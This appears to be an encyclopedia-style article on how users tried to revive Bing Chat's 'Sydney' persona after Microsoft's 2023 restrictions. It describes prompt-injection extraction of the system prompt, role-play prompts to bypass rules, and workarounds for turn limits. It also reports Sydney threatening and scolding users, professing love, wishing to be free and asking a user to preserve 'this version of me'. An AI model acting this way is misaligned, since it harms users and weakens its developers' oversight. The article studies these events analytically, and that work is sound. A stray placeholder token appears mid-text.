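# Attempts to revive Bing Chat's Sydney persona after Microsoft's February 2023 restrictions

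## Sydney before the restrictions and the leak of its rules

Sydney was Microsoft's internal codename for Bing Chat, the chatbot it launched with its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 and later renamed Copilot. Within days users were applying the name more narrowly, to an emotional, argumentative character that appeared in some of the chatbot's replies. This character quarrelled with people, threatened a few of them and declared love to a newspaper columnist. On 17 February Microsoft restricted the service, partly by capping the length of conversations, and the character became much harder to reach. Some users wanted it back but could not change the model or Microsoft's settings, so they tried to revive it through the text they typed. They called the chatbot by its old name, pasted in its leaked instructions or gave it passages from earlier conversations.

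To judge whether any of these attempts brought the persona back, readers need to know how Sydney behaved before the restrictions and why typed text might be expected to produce a character.

### How text shapes a chatbot's character

Bing Chat ran on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict which words come next. The model's predictions depend only on what it learned in training and on the text it is given, called the context. In Bing Chat, the context began with a system prompt (Microsoft calls it a "metaprompt"), a set of instructions from the developer that the user did not see. After that came the user's messages and Bing's replies, in order, together with text from any web pages the search engine had fetched.

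Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) explained that the model processes the entire conversation as a single document and tries to continue it. The software adds each user message to the end of the document, and the model predicts what follows, a fragment at a time. That prediction appears on the screen as Bing's reply and becomes part of the document for the next turn. By the tenth turn, the document already contains nine of the model's own replies, and if those are sulky, the tenth is likely to be sulky too. A new chat discards the document and starts again from the system prompt.

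AI Incident Database's *Improv AI* compares Sydney's behaviour to improvised theatre, where an actor accepts whatever premise a partner offers and builds on it. The comparison fits conversations in which the user set the tone better than it fits the one that became an argument after the user asked about cinema times.

A persona is a consistent character that a chatbot's replies display, with its own tone and claims about itself. Training, the system prompt and the conversation can all affect which persona appears. Microsoft could influence the training and the system prompt. It could also add an output filter, a separate check that deletes or replaces a reply after the model has generated it. Users could influence the persona only through the conversation.

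### The codename before the launch

Microsoft was using the name Sydney well before it had OpenAI's newest model. From 2017, the company built separate bots for different websites and services, and it later moved to a single bot named Sydney, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*, which draws on reporting by The Verge. Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, said that the company began testing Sydney in India in late 2020, using what she called "earlier models". Bing users who encountered it saw a blue orb in a chat window, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Has Been Secretly Testing Its Bing Chatbot 'Sydney' For Years*. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023) reports that people familiar with the work told The Verge that the first versions had far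 less personality than the one that became famous.

In the summer of 2022, OpenAI showed Microsoft a new model. Microsoft then built Prometheus, a system that combined the next generation of OpenAI's GPT models with Bing's search results. Prometheus powered the public chatbot.

The first known complaint about Sydney's manners came between that demonstration and the launch, on 23 November 2022, when Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted an exchange on Microsoft's support forum. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), Sydney "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "alone and powerless". According to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023), another forum user wanted the bot fixed or removed, and the customer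 service representative who answered seemed not to know what product the complaint was about. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote in February 2023 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining", but later conceded that his team had apparently missed some cases.

The replies come from a single forum post. Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that they were authentic, and Microsoft did not comment on them. Their date makes a hoax less likely, because there was no public Sydney to imitate in November 2022, yet they closely resemble the replies that users in the United States posted three months later. If they are genuine, the hostile tone came before the press coverage and cannot have been a product of it. It is less clear which model wrote them. Roulston's phrase "earlier models" refers to the models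 used when testing began in 2020, and by November 2022 Microsoft had already seen OpenAI's new model.

### The leaked rules

Bing Chat's system prompt became public almost as soon as the chatbot did. Kevin Liu, a Stanford University student, got the chatbot to print the hidden text at the top of its context. He used prompt injection, which is writing a message that the model follows in place of the developer's instructions. According to The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"*, the data scientist Riley Goodside had found this weakness in GPT-3 in September 2022, and the British programmer Simon Willison named it. The weakness exists because the model receives Microsoft's instructions and the user's messages as a single document to continue, and nothing guarantees that it will follow Microsoft's instructions over the user's.

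A second student, Marvin von Hagen, then obtained the same list with another kind of prompt injection, posing as an OpenAI developer. A model can make up instructions when asked for its own, but getting the same text by two different methods made it less likely that the list was invented. By the Friday of that week, Liu's first method had stopped working, and he soon found another that worked.

Sources disagree on whether the leak happened on 8 or 9 February. Ars Technica dates Liu's extraction to Wednesday 8 February, the day after the launch, and von Hagen's to Thursday 9 February. MSPoweruser's *New Bing discloses alias 'Sydney,' other original directives after prompt injection attack* embeds Liu's tweet with the date 9 February, and Willison (2023) quoted the rules in a blog post dated the same day. Time zones probably explain the difference, since a tweet sent from California on Wednesday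 evening is dated Thursday in Europe. Liu's extraction most likely took place on 8 February, Californian time, and von Hagen's on 9 February.

The leaked text introduced Bing Chat by its codename, Sydney, which was the grammatical subject of many of the rules that followed. Under the four rules on identity, Sydney was the chat mode of Bing search, should identify as "Bing Search" and not as an assistant, should introduce itself with "This is Bing" only at the start of a conversation, and should not disclose the alias Sydney. Other rules called for informative, logical, positive and entertaining answers, and prohibited copyrighted lyrics, jokes that could hurt a group of people, and creative writing for politicians. If a user asked to see or change the rules, Sydney should tell them that the rules were "confidential and permanent".

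Microsoft had to write the name "Sydney" in the rules to tell the model to hide it, so in those first days the name was already in the model's context many times before a user typed it. In the rules quoted by Ars Technica, Willison and The Decoder, Microsoft told the model to be cheerful and to refuse requests respectfully. None of those rules called for the character's love, grievance or threats, so they explain the name but not the behaviour that users later tried to revive.

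On 14 February Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine. In *These are Microsoft’s Bing AI secret rules*, Roulston says Sydney was the code name of a chat experience the company had previously explored. She also called the rules "part of an evolving list of controls", so the leaked text could only show them as they stood at one time.

Some readers still doubted the leak, and a remark from inside Microsoft supported them. Parakhin said on Twitter that the real prompt would have contained "few-shots", or sample dialogues that show a model what a good reply looks like. The first published versions had none. Sceptics in the online discussion that followed concluded that the leak left out major parts of the prompt. They also suspected that Bing had added lines, because some versions listed update and delete commands that the system was very unlikely to have. They considered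 details in the leak unreliable until confirmed elsewhere, since a model filling gaps would produce much the same guesses as an outsider.

One user countered that they had got the same text many times without Bing searching the web, and that it changed when Microsoft updated the product, as would be expected of a live prompt but not a memorised one. The same user later extracted what looked like a sample dialogue, so at least one of the missing parts may have been there all along. The chief sceptic partly conceded, saying the leaks were neither wholly false nor wholly real or complete.

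That position is compatible with Microsoft's confirmation and is probably right. The short rules about the name are the most reliable part, since two students obtained them separately and Microsoft confirmed the list. The longer versions that circulated afterwards are less reliable. Anyone who later pasted "Sydney's rules" into a chat was therefore giving the model something close to its old instructions, with parts missing and possibly some that Microsoft never wrote.

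### The character that users met

On 13 February a Twitter user, Jon Uleis, shared an exchange in which somebody had asked Bing where the second Avatar film was showing. Bing insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the person's phone might have a virus, and added: "You have not been a good user". Other testers who corrected the date were told to change their attitude, according to Fortune (2023). Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, got worse. GBH_PLACEHOLDER

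GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reported that Bing eventually compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

Such replies were hard to produce on demand. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, tried the prompts from the circulating stories and failed each time to get similar results. He succeeded only when he followed up on a tweet by von Hagen, whom Bing had threatened for publishing its rules. A single failed attempt, before or after the restrictions, is therefore weak evidence that Bing could not produce such replies.

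The fullest record is a conversation of about two hours and 10,000 words that the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose had with Bing on the evening of 14 February. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) distinguishes the helpful "Search Bing" from the moody Sydney, which emerged as the conversation grew long and personal. The transcript shows that Roose supplied much of Sydney himself, including the name, which he offered when Bing declined to give its codename. Bing then described its rules as "confidential and permanent". The leaked rules use the same words, but Bing could have found them online, since the leak was already public and Bing could search the web.

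Roose next brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a person that he or she represses, and asked Bing to speak as its own shadow self as freely as possible. Bing warned that this was "not the real me", then said it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. A later message about deadly viruses and nuclear codes disappeared, apparently because an output filter replaced it with an error notice.

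Bing's declaration of love is better evidence of a persona, because Roose had not asked for it. After about an hour, Bing said that it was really Sydney and that it was in love with him. When Roose said he was happily married, Bing contradicted him. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice with links, then returned to the subject of love. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why Bing had professed love, but that the length and range of the chat may have contributed.

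These reports yield a checklist for later claims of a revival. Every item on it counts for more when the user's own text did not supply it:

- The reply gives its name as Sydney. Alone this is weak, since users often typed the name first and the leaked rules are full of it.
- It professes love or hurt feelings toward the user.
- It complains about its rules or about Microsoft's control, and wishes to be free or alive.
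- It turns on a user who disagrees, by insisting on a plain error, scolding, insulting or threatening.
- It runs to strings of short sentences with the same opening, and to emojis.
- It comes back to its theme after the user has changed the subject.

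## Microsoft's restrictions and how Bing answered to the name Sydney

About a week after the launch, Microsoft described the problems in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, without using the name Sydney. The company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, and people could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". It explained that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes took on the tone of the person writing to it. Microsoft expected most people never to run into this, since it took a lot of prompting.

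On 17 February 2023, Microsoft restricted Bing Chat. It announced only a limit on the length of chats, but users soon found that Bing also refused to talk about itself. Because Microsoft explained these refusals only later and in general terms, much of what follows relies on inferring from Bing's replies what the company had changed.

### The cap on chat length

In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one user message and Bing's reply. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and the user had to click a broom icon to clear the context. Microsoft repeated that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model".

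Microsoft supported the five-turn limit with usage data showing that the vast majority of users found their answer within 5 turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. If each side's contribution counts as a message, 50 messages make 25 turns, so the 1% covers only chats at least five times as long as the limit allowed. Microsoft gave no share for chats of 6 to 24 turns, which the limit also cut short.

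Mikhail Parakhin explained the confusion more fully on Twitter. In long conversations, he wrote, the model lost track of who had said what and continued the existing pattern, so an argument was likely to keep going. Some users had written rude or strange messages for several turns, until the model began predicting the user's next message instead of replying. Starting a new conversation solved the problem. When somebody called the forced restarts a fix of sorts, Parakhin agreed that they were "Not the best way—just the fastest".

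With a limit of 5 turns, the model never had more than four of its own earlier replies to imitate, and clearing the context removed even those. Roose's two-hour conversation could hardly have taken place in one such chat. But the cap did not restrict what a single message contained, so a user could set the tone in the opening message instead of building it up over a long conversation.

Microsoft began to loosen the cap within days. In *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, posted on 21 February, it blamed "a handful of cases" for the original limit, said that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate chats, and acknowledged that many users wanted longer chats back. Parakhin had polled his followers about the limits, and 94% of the 64 respondents wanted more than 6 turns a session and 60 a day. He told them that longer sessions would require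 a second call to a model to detect when the user had changed the subject, which would use up computing capacity and lengthen the waiting list. In another tweet he called the limits a short-term measure that Microsoft would relax once it had better protection against jailbreaks, messages that get a model to break its rules.

Executives announced most of the later increases on Twitter. Parakhin raised the daily total to 100 and stopped counting ordinary searches towards it, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* dated that change to 24 February. Users noticed a limit of 8 turns a session in early March, according to the site's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*, but the limit briefly slipped back to 6, as the 120-turn article also reported. Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's consumer marketing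 chief, then announced 10 turns a session in a tweet included in Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023). The next increase was to 15 turns a session and 150 a day, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft ups Bing Chat’s daily chat turn limit to 150* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. Microsoft then tested 20 turns a session over a weekend, as Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* reported, and kept that limit until June. Jordi Ribas, who led engineering for Bing, announced the June increase to 30 turns a session and 300 a day in a tweet reproduced in Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023).

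| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Microsoft's blog |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Microsoft's blog |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Tweet by Parakhin |
| Early March | 8 | 100 | Users' reports |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Tweet by Mehdi |
| About 14 March | 15 | 150 | Technology press |
| From mid-March | 20 | 200 | Tweets by Microsoft executives |
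| 1–2 June | 30 | 300 | Tweet by Ribas, then Microsoft's release notes |

By mid-March, a session could again reach 15 turns, the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble. The cap no longer ruled out the kind of conversation in which Sydney had appeared, so if the persona was still rare that spring, there was another reason.

### Filters, instructions and training

Twitter user Peter Yang listed the changes of 17 February as he found them, and The Algorithmic Bridge reprinted his list. It included the two numerical limits and "No chats about Bing AI itself", a rule that does not appear in Microsoft's announcement.

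Microsoft described its other safeguards in *The new Bing* (April 2023), a document on its approach to responsible AI. Separate programs called classifiers sort text into categories and can flag potentially harmful search queries, user messages and replies that the model has already generated. The system may then withhold the reply, steer the user to a different topic or redirect them to ordinary search. In the same document, Microsoft described the turn limits as a remedy for "conversational drift".

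Microsoft confirmed that it had an output filter but did not say when it had introduced it. Users had seen one operating before 17 February. One of Bing's messages to Roose vanished on 14 February. The next day Nathan Edwards, a reviews editor at The Verge, lost a reply in the same way, started recording his screen and captured the text of another before Bing deleted it. On 16 February the philosopher Seth Lazar posted a recording in which Bing threatened him and then deleted the threat.

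The model had written each of the deleted messages before a separate filter removed them. After the restrictions, a user who saw only polite refusals therefore could not tell whether the model had stopped writing in Sydney's voice or the filter was removing more of what it wrote.

The metaprompt is harder to assess because Microsoft confirmed using one to guide Bing's behaviour, but the only example line it gave was a harmless instruction to use the customer's preferred language. A spokesperson told Bloomberg on 22 February that the company had "updated the service several times in response to user feedback". This could mean a new metaprompt, a stricter filter or both.

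Evidence for retraining comes mainly from the tone settings Microsoft introduced around the start of March. Precise gave shorter answers focused on search, Creative gave longer and more descriptive ones, and Balanced fell in between. Parakhin had written earlier that his team could make Bing either very creative or very grounded, but that it was "super-hard to get both". When somebody asked him on 1 March what the new switch changed, his list included "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models, different prompts". Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce the kind of answers human raters prefer.

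A senior Microsoft executive said that the tone settings used models with different training, but he was describing a feature that arrived roughly two weeks after the restrictions. A turn limit or a filter is also much quicker to change than a model, so retraining is an unlikely explanation for the sudden change on 17 February. It is more plausible from March onwards.

There is some reason to think the problem lay in the model's training. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing out a chatbot without training the underlying model further, and had said that reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time. A cap and a filter could hide such responses or make them rarer, but would not change the model's tendency to produce them.

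In the release notes that introduced the tone settings, Microsoft also said it had changed some behaviours that constrained Bing's replies unnecessarily or made them "appear defensive or adversarial". A curt reply from late February therefore came from a version of Bing that Microsoft itself soon judged too prickly. Microsoft did not say whether it had made the change through the metaprompt, the filter or training.

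Microsoft also had a way to measure whether such changes worked. Its staff wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, a program played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results using guidelines Microsoft had adapted from those used by expert linguists. This produced a score for harmful content each time the product changed. Microsoft described the method but published no scores, and it designed the templates to find harmful content in general, so there is no public figure for how often Bing spoke in Sydney's manner before or after 17 February.

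### The rule against discussing sentience

A more specific and widely circulated claim about the metaprompt is that Microsoft told Bing to end a conversation when it disagreed with the user and to refuse to discuss "life, existence or sentience". The claim appears in *Sydney Bing Wikipedia Article*, which the writer of the encyclopedia's entry on Sydney released into the public domain. If true, this would explain much of how Bing behaved in late February.

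The two sources now cited for the claim support it poorly. *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams* (Villarreal, 2023) is a political essay that argues from a Marxist perspective against both utopian and dystopian predictions about AI. Marvin von Hagen, one of the students who had extracted Bing's rules, posted the other source, *Microsoft GitHub Copilot Chat's confidential system prompt*, in May 2023. It contains the instructions in question almost word for word, but they belong to GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers made by a Microsoft subsidiary, and the text begins by describing the model as "an AI programming assistant".

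Even so, the claim is probably correct. Parts of the Copilot text seem meant for another product. A programming assistant has little obvious need for a rule against discussing existence, and it would be less useful if it ended the conversation whenever a programmer disagreed with it. The text also describes its rules as "confidential and permanent", a phrase from the Bing rules that leaked in February. The simplest explanation is that GitHub adapted instructions Microsoft had written for Bing.

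A later version of Bing's instructions that circulated online provides better support. The instructions open by describing the model as the chat mode of Microsoft Bing search. They then tell it to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience, refuse argumentative discussions, and stop replying and end the conversation when it disagrees with the user. They also forbid it to discuss itself, its opinions, its rules or "the Sydney chatbot".

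This copy is undated and did not come from Microsoft, so it is weaker evidence than the February rules, which the company confirmed. This copy and the Copilot text together make it likely that Bing's metaprompt contained these rules by May 2023. Neither text can show that Microsoft added them on 17 February. The best evidence for that date is how Bing replied to people in the following days.

### Calling Bing by its old name

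Davey Alba, a reporter at Bloomberg, tried the chatbot on Wednesday 22 February. The Star's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’* (2023) carries her full report. She began by thanking Bing for being so cheerful, and it replied that it was happy to help. Bing then suggested several follow-up questions, and Alba clicked one that asked how it felt about being a search engine. Bing replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation, and that it was still learning and appreciated her patience. When she asked whether she had said something wrong, she got several blank responses.

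Alba then asked about Sydney, but Bing showed no knowledge of this earlier version of itself inside Microsoft. She asked whether she could call it Sydney as a pretend name, with the understanding that it was really Bing. Bing replied that it had nothing to tell her about Sydney and added, "This conversation is over. Goodbye."

Her test produced three different kinds of reply, and they probably did not all have the same cause.

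The refusal to talk about feelings was scripted. A blogger who had used Bing since 15 February reported the same wording in *I am Sydney*, followed by a folded-hands emoji. Two people who asked different questions are unlikely to have received the same two sentences if the model wrote each reply afresh. The blogger believed that a filter substituted this text whenever Bing produced a reply about itself. That fits Microsoft's description of classifiers that withhold generated replies, although a classifier that reacted to the user's message would look the same on the screen. Alternatively, the metaprompt may have told the model to use those exact words.

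Bing itself had suggested the question that triggered the refusal Alba received. The part of the system that wrote suggestions seems not to have been coordinated with whatever enforced the new restrictions. A separate filter would easily explain this. A single set of instructions governing both would explain it less easily, but models do not follow instructions consistently enough to rule that out.

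The blogger's account is also useful because it includes a rough comparison of Bing's answers to the same question before and after the restrictions. Before the restrictions, the blogger asked Bing how it told the blogger's messages from its own, and it explained that each message carried a hidden label showing who had written it. Afterwards, Bing answered the same question with the scripted refusal. The blogger then asked how a user could tell the messages apart, and Bing correctly replied that the user's messages were in blue bubbles on the right. When the blogger said that the user's device showed only plain text, Bing suggested relying on contextual clues.

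The two questions were about the same conversation and used similar vocabulary, but only one called for a description of Bing's own workings. That subject, and not just particular words, seems to have triggered the restriction. The comparison is limited because the blogger reconstructed the earlier conversations from memory. The blogger also dated the change to "February 16 or so", a day before Microsoft's announcement.

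The model probably wrote the reply to Alba's request to use the name Sydney, since the reply repeated the name and declined her particular request. The model also seems to have been following an instruction, since Bing had discussed its codename freely with some users earlier in the month. The later version of the metaprompt contains rules to refuse to discuss the Sydney chatbot and to end the conversation, which would produce this result. Microsoft could instead have prepared a stock reply for messages containing the name, and the one exchange Alba reported is not enough to tell which happened.

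The abrupt "Goodbye" is weak evidence that the old persona remained. The conversation had ended, so Bing did not call itself Sydney, express hurt, complain about its rules or return to the subject later. A model following an instruction to stop talking could sound equally rude without having any persona.

Alba's blank responses are the most ambiguous of the three. The model may have generated text that the filter withheld entirely. That would match the disappearing messages from before the restrictions, except that Edwards and Lazar saw those messages before they vanished. The model may also have produced nothing because it had been instructed to stop replying, or the blanks may have come from a fault in software that Microsoft was changing every day. A blank response cannot count as a suppressed appearance of Sydney unless somebody recorded the text before it disappeared.

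Bing gave a fourth kind of reply to a different user. Gizmodo's *Sydney, We Barely Knew You* described people on Reddit searching for any hint that the persona had survived. One of them wrote, "Please give us a sign that you're still there, Sydney. We miss you." Bing offered to help and wrote a possible blog post about asking Sydney for a sign. It added that the post was not an official statement from Bing or Microsoft.

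Gizmodo wrote that Bing "pretended not to understand", but Bing may simply have taken the plea literally as a writing task. It described its text as a "medium blog post in an enthusiastic style", which reads like a length, a format and a tone selected on a writing form. The user may have typed the plea into a tool for drafting text, or the model may have mistaken it for a writing request.

In this odd reply, Bing repeated the name Sydney from the user's message instead of refusing or ending the chat. Microsoft therefore does not seem to have blocked every message that contained the word, at least not in every part of the product. A complete block would have been awkward for a search engine, since Sydney is also the largest city in Australia. Alba's conversation more likely ended because she proposed calling Bing Sydney than because her message contained the name.

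All these tests were small. Alba and the Reddit user each described one attempt to invoke the name, and the blogger asked about Bing's workings without calling it Sydney. Nobody sent the same message many times to see how often each kind of reply appeared, a serious gap because the same model can answer the same message differently each time. The tests show that, within a week of the restrictions, using the name could end a conversation or produce a harmless misunderstanding, but they cannot rule out that it sometimes worked.

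Microsoft kept adjusting how readily Bing ended chats. In June 2023 it was still planning to improve what it called the "disengagement rate", according to Neowin. Bing was ending enough chats for Microsoft to want to improve the rate, so an ended chat in those months did not necessarily mean that the user had come close to Sydney.

### Users' reactions and the "old codename"

Many users disliked the restricted Bing. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported a backlash on social media, and the blogger found the Bing forum on Reddit "mourning the death of Sydney". Some users called the chatbot useless, and others said Microsoft had "lobotomized" it, a word Ars Technica used in a headline on the day of the restrictions. A few argued that Sydney had been sentient.

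Users objected to the 5-turn limit for two reasons. Some wanted longer conversations because they were using Bing for research or writing, and Microsoft's posts responded to them. Others missed the Sydney character, which Microsoft did not suggest it would bring back. Because both groups opposed the limit, the size of the backlash is a poor guide to how many people wanted Sydney.

"Lobotomized" was also a misleading word for the changes Microsoft had documented, because it implies that the model itself was altered. The turn cap and the output filter left the model intact, and a new metaprompt would have changed only its input. If the model was the same, the right text might still draw out the same character, so the attempts at revival had some basis. The old character might be harder to reach, or gone, if Microsoft had retrained the model.

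When Microsoft announced the tone settings, some users hoped that Creative, which gave longer and more imaginative answers, would officially bring Sydney back. According to MSPoweruser, users who tried to provoke Bing at the time still found it evasive. One user said the settings would not restore the old Sydney and described the option as a way to get creative output without a personality or displays of emotion.

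On 23 February, a Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that "Sydney is an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models." The statement was accurate about the name's origin but omitted how recently Microsoft had used it. Two weeks earlier, the name still appeared throughout the rules for the public chatbot.

Microsoft was also still using the name internally. MSPoweruser recounted that Bleeping Computer, a technology news site, had found Microsoft developers testing extra chat modes called Sydney, Assistant, Friend and Game. When Lawrence Abrams of Bleeping Computer described a sad situation to two of the modes, Friend responded with more sympathy, while Sydney offered tips for handling sadness. Getting Bing to answer as Sydney therefore did not necessarily bring back the persona that people missed.

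## User reports of pasting the leaked rules and old transcripts

Some users tried to give Bing more context than its old name, such as the leaked rules or passages from earlier conversations with Sydney.

There is little evidence that pasting the leaked rules or old Sydney transcripts into Bing revived the persona after 17 February 2023. A short search of Reddit, Twitter and LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, found no dated post from the rest of that year in which someone tried this and published the full reply. The search did not cover posts inside the "FreeSydney" groups on Reddit, which may contain such reports. In a Twitter thread of 24 February, Storey (2023) claimed to have revived Sydney in the restricted Bing, then added an update for readers who had trouble repeating it.

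The better-documented cases come from the days before the restrictions, when Bing read articles and tweets about itself. What it read could change its behaviour greatly and in ways that were hard to predict.

### Replies to an article and a tweet about Bing

On 13 February, the Reddit user mirobin described asking Bing whether it was vulnerable to prompt injection. Bing said it was not. When mirobin told it to read an Ars Technica article about the attack that had exposed its rules, Bing became very hostile and eventually ended the chat.

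For about an hour, mirobin kept restarting the chat and rewording the opening message based on Bing's earlier reactions. The version that worked warned Bing that the article was about Bing itself, asked it to check the source, and told it which reaction to avoid. Bing then accepted that the article could be true. It called the article "very disturbing and upsetting", said it felt confused and scared, and asked how it could find out whether somebody had hacked it. In the long conversation that followed, it would not trust information from the user and insisted on searching for the answers.

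Towards the end, Bing called mirobin a friend and asked twice whether the user wanted to save the conversation. When mirobin said yes, Bing urged the user to do so. When mirobin asked why, Bing said it wanted to preserve "this version of me and this version of you".

Some of this emotion came from mirobin, whose opening message had told Bing not to feel scared or guilty, so Bing's statement that it was scared is weak evidence of a persona. Bing also said that the conversation had meant something to it "too", which suggests that mirobin had said so first. Bing's style is stronger evidence, because its closing messages are strings of very short sentences and all repeat the same thanks, and mirobin did not write that way.

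The user posted the exchange as text, without screenshots, so anybody could have altered it. But Ars Technica tested the claim with its own article and reported that it had confirmed the behaviour. Few of the other stories about Sydney were reproduced by a second party.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, described a similar exchange in *AI #1*. Bing called an article about itself misleading, unfair and a hoax. It then called the author of the prompt injection attack its enemy, and then the user, who had insisted that the attack was real. Mowshowitz was reviewing examples that other people had published, so this may be one of the exchanges already described.

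After Benj Edwards of Ars Technica wrote about Bing's reaction to the first article, Bing became hostile to him too. Dupré reports in *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* that it called him "the culprit and the enemy".

Marvin von Hagen had published Bing's rules on Twitter. When he later asked Bing what it thought of him, its web search found his tweet, so he did not need to supply an article. He posted Bing's reply on 14 February, and Know Your Meme's *Bing Chat / Hi Sydney* reproduces it. Bing called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality", told him not to hack it again, and said that its rules mattered more than not harming him.

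In mirobin's first attempt, the hostility followed an argument in which Bing denied the weakness and the user produced an article to prove it wrong. Von Hagen had only asked a question about himself, so his case is better evidence that a page could set off the hostile tone without provocation from the user, although the page described him as having exposed the rules.

However, the page alone was not enough. Ben Thompson of Stratechery asked Bing about von Hagen soon afterwards, and it replied that the tweet did not bother it and that von Hagen seemed friendly and intelligent. Thompson then asked how it would take revenge if it had no rules, but it declined to answer. It wrote several paragraphs about revenge only after he told it to pretend to be Sydney without any rules, and the output filter deleted them before he could take a screenshot.

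Bing had found the same person's tweet in both conversations, but it responded with a threat in the first and a compliment in the second. The replies may have differed because Bing was addressing von Hagen in one conversation and discussing him with someone else in the other. They may also have differed by chance. Thompson's experience at least shows that a later user could supply the same material and get a very different reply from the one in the famous screenshot.

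Thompson also found that once Sydney had appeared, a question that made Bing run an ordinary search was likely to bring back the helpful search assistant, and sometimes he had to start again. He thought the most recent answer carried the most weight, so search results could push Bing towards the persona or away from it, depending on their subject.

Ben Thompson's last conversation with Sydney ended in a quarrel because he had called it a girl and refused to apologise. Bing told him that he was not a good person, said it would block and forget him, and wrote "Goodbye, Ben". So Bing was already ending chats before Microsoft restricted it. When Bing said goodbye to Davey Alba on 22 February, it made none of these reproaches.

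### Text modelled on the leaked rules

The closest thing to a report of pasted rules also dates from just before the restrictions. The blogger who wrote *I am Sydney* got access on 15 February and tried to persuade Bing that the blogger was the chatbot and Bing was the human. The blogger did this by typing statements about being Bing that closely followed the leaked rules on identity.

Bing refused to swap roles. It replied that it was Bing, told the blogger to stop impersonating it, and said that doing so was "not very nice". The blogger tried several variations without much progress, then opened two chats and passed messages between them. The two chats accused each other of impersonation, and later of being repetitive and boring.

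The reply has the scolding manner that other users had reported, but it came from a version of Bing in which Sydney was still easy to bring out. The text borrowed from the rules may have done little to cause it, because almost anyone who contradicted Bing that week risked a similar reply, and the blogger was contradicting it about its own identity. The blogger was writing from memory, so the wording is approximate.

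In one of the blogger's messages, the supposed Bing said its favourite colour was lilac. Bing again complained of manipulation, but said that its own favourite colour was lilac, and gave the same answer when asked directly. This bears on every later claim of a revival because Bing adopted a detail from the message as a fact about itself even though it had rejected the role the blogger wanted it to play.

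A user who pasted in a description of Sydney could bring back Sydney's traits. How much the resulting reply proves depends on what the user pasted. If it was only the leaked rules, a reply that merely used the name Sydney would prove very little, but a declaration of love would be much more interesting, because the rules don't tell the model to make one. An old transcript already contains both the name and the emotion, so a model that continues it in the same voice may only be copying.

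After Microsoft restricted Bing, the blogger called the new version "a tough nut to crack" but thought there was probably still some way to manipulate it. The blogger did not report trying the role reversal again.

Pasting the leaked rules would have worked poorly under the later version of Bing's instructions, which forbade it to discuss its rules or Sydney, because the pasted text brought up both subjects. If those instructions were already in force in late February, Bing most likely ended the chat, and few people would have thought that worth posting.

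### Carrying an earlier conversation into a new chat

On 2 March, a Reddit user called al4fred described how he continued his conversations past the 6-turn limit then in place. He asked Bing to summarise the chat in under 2,000 characters, then pasted the summary at the start of a new one to give Bing what he called a sort of "memory" of the old chat. "Bing doesn't seem to mind it," he wrote, according to OnMSFT's *Here’s one way to get around Bing Chat’s 6 message limit* (2023).

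This is the closest dated case to transcript seeding, which is putting text from an earlier Sydney conversation into a new chat so that the model continues in the same voice. The restricted Bing accepted an account of a previous conversation and built on it, so a user could restore some of the context that was cleared at the end of a session.

al4fred wanted to continue a discussion and did not claim that Sydney had returned. He used a summary, which keeps the subject of a conversation but loses most of its tone, and Bing had written that summary under whatever restrictions applied at the time. Pasting Sydney's own words would be a more direct test, but nobody appears to have published a dated test of this kind from those months.

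Length would have been another obstacle. If al4fred asked for 2,000 characters because that was the message limit, a user could paste only about 350 words at once. Kevin Roose's conversation with Sydney ran to about 10,000 words, so one message could have held about 3.5% of it. Anyone seeding a chat with the transcript would have had to choose an excerpt, probably a dramatic one, and that choice would have influenced the reply.

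Users had many old conversations to choose from. Bing had suggested that mirobin copy the chat into a document, take a screenshot or share it with other people. One reader of the exchange concluded that Bing was trying to store memories on the web, where its search could find them later. Another replied that the model could not want anything and that its apparent desire was part of the fiction.

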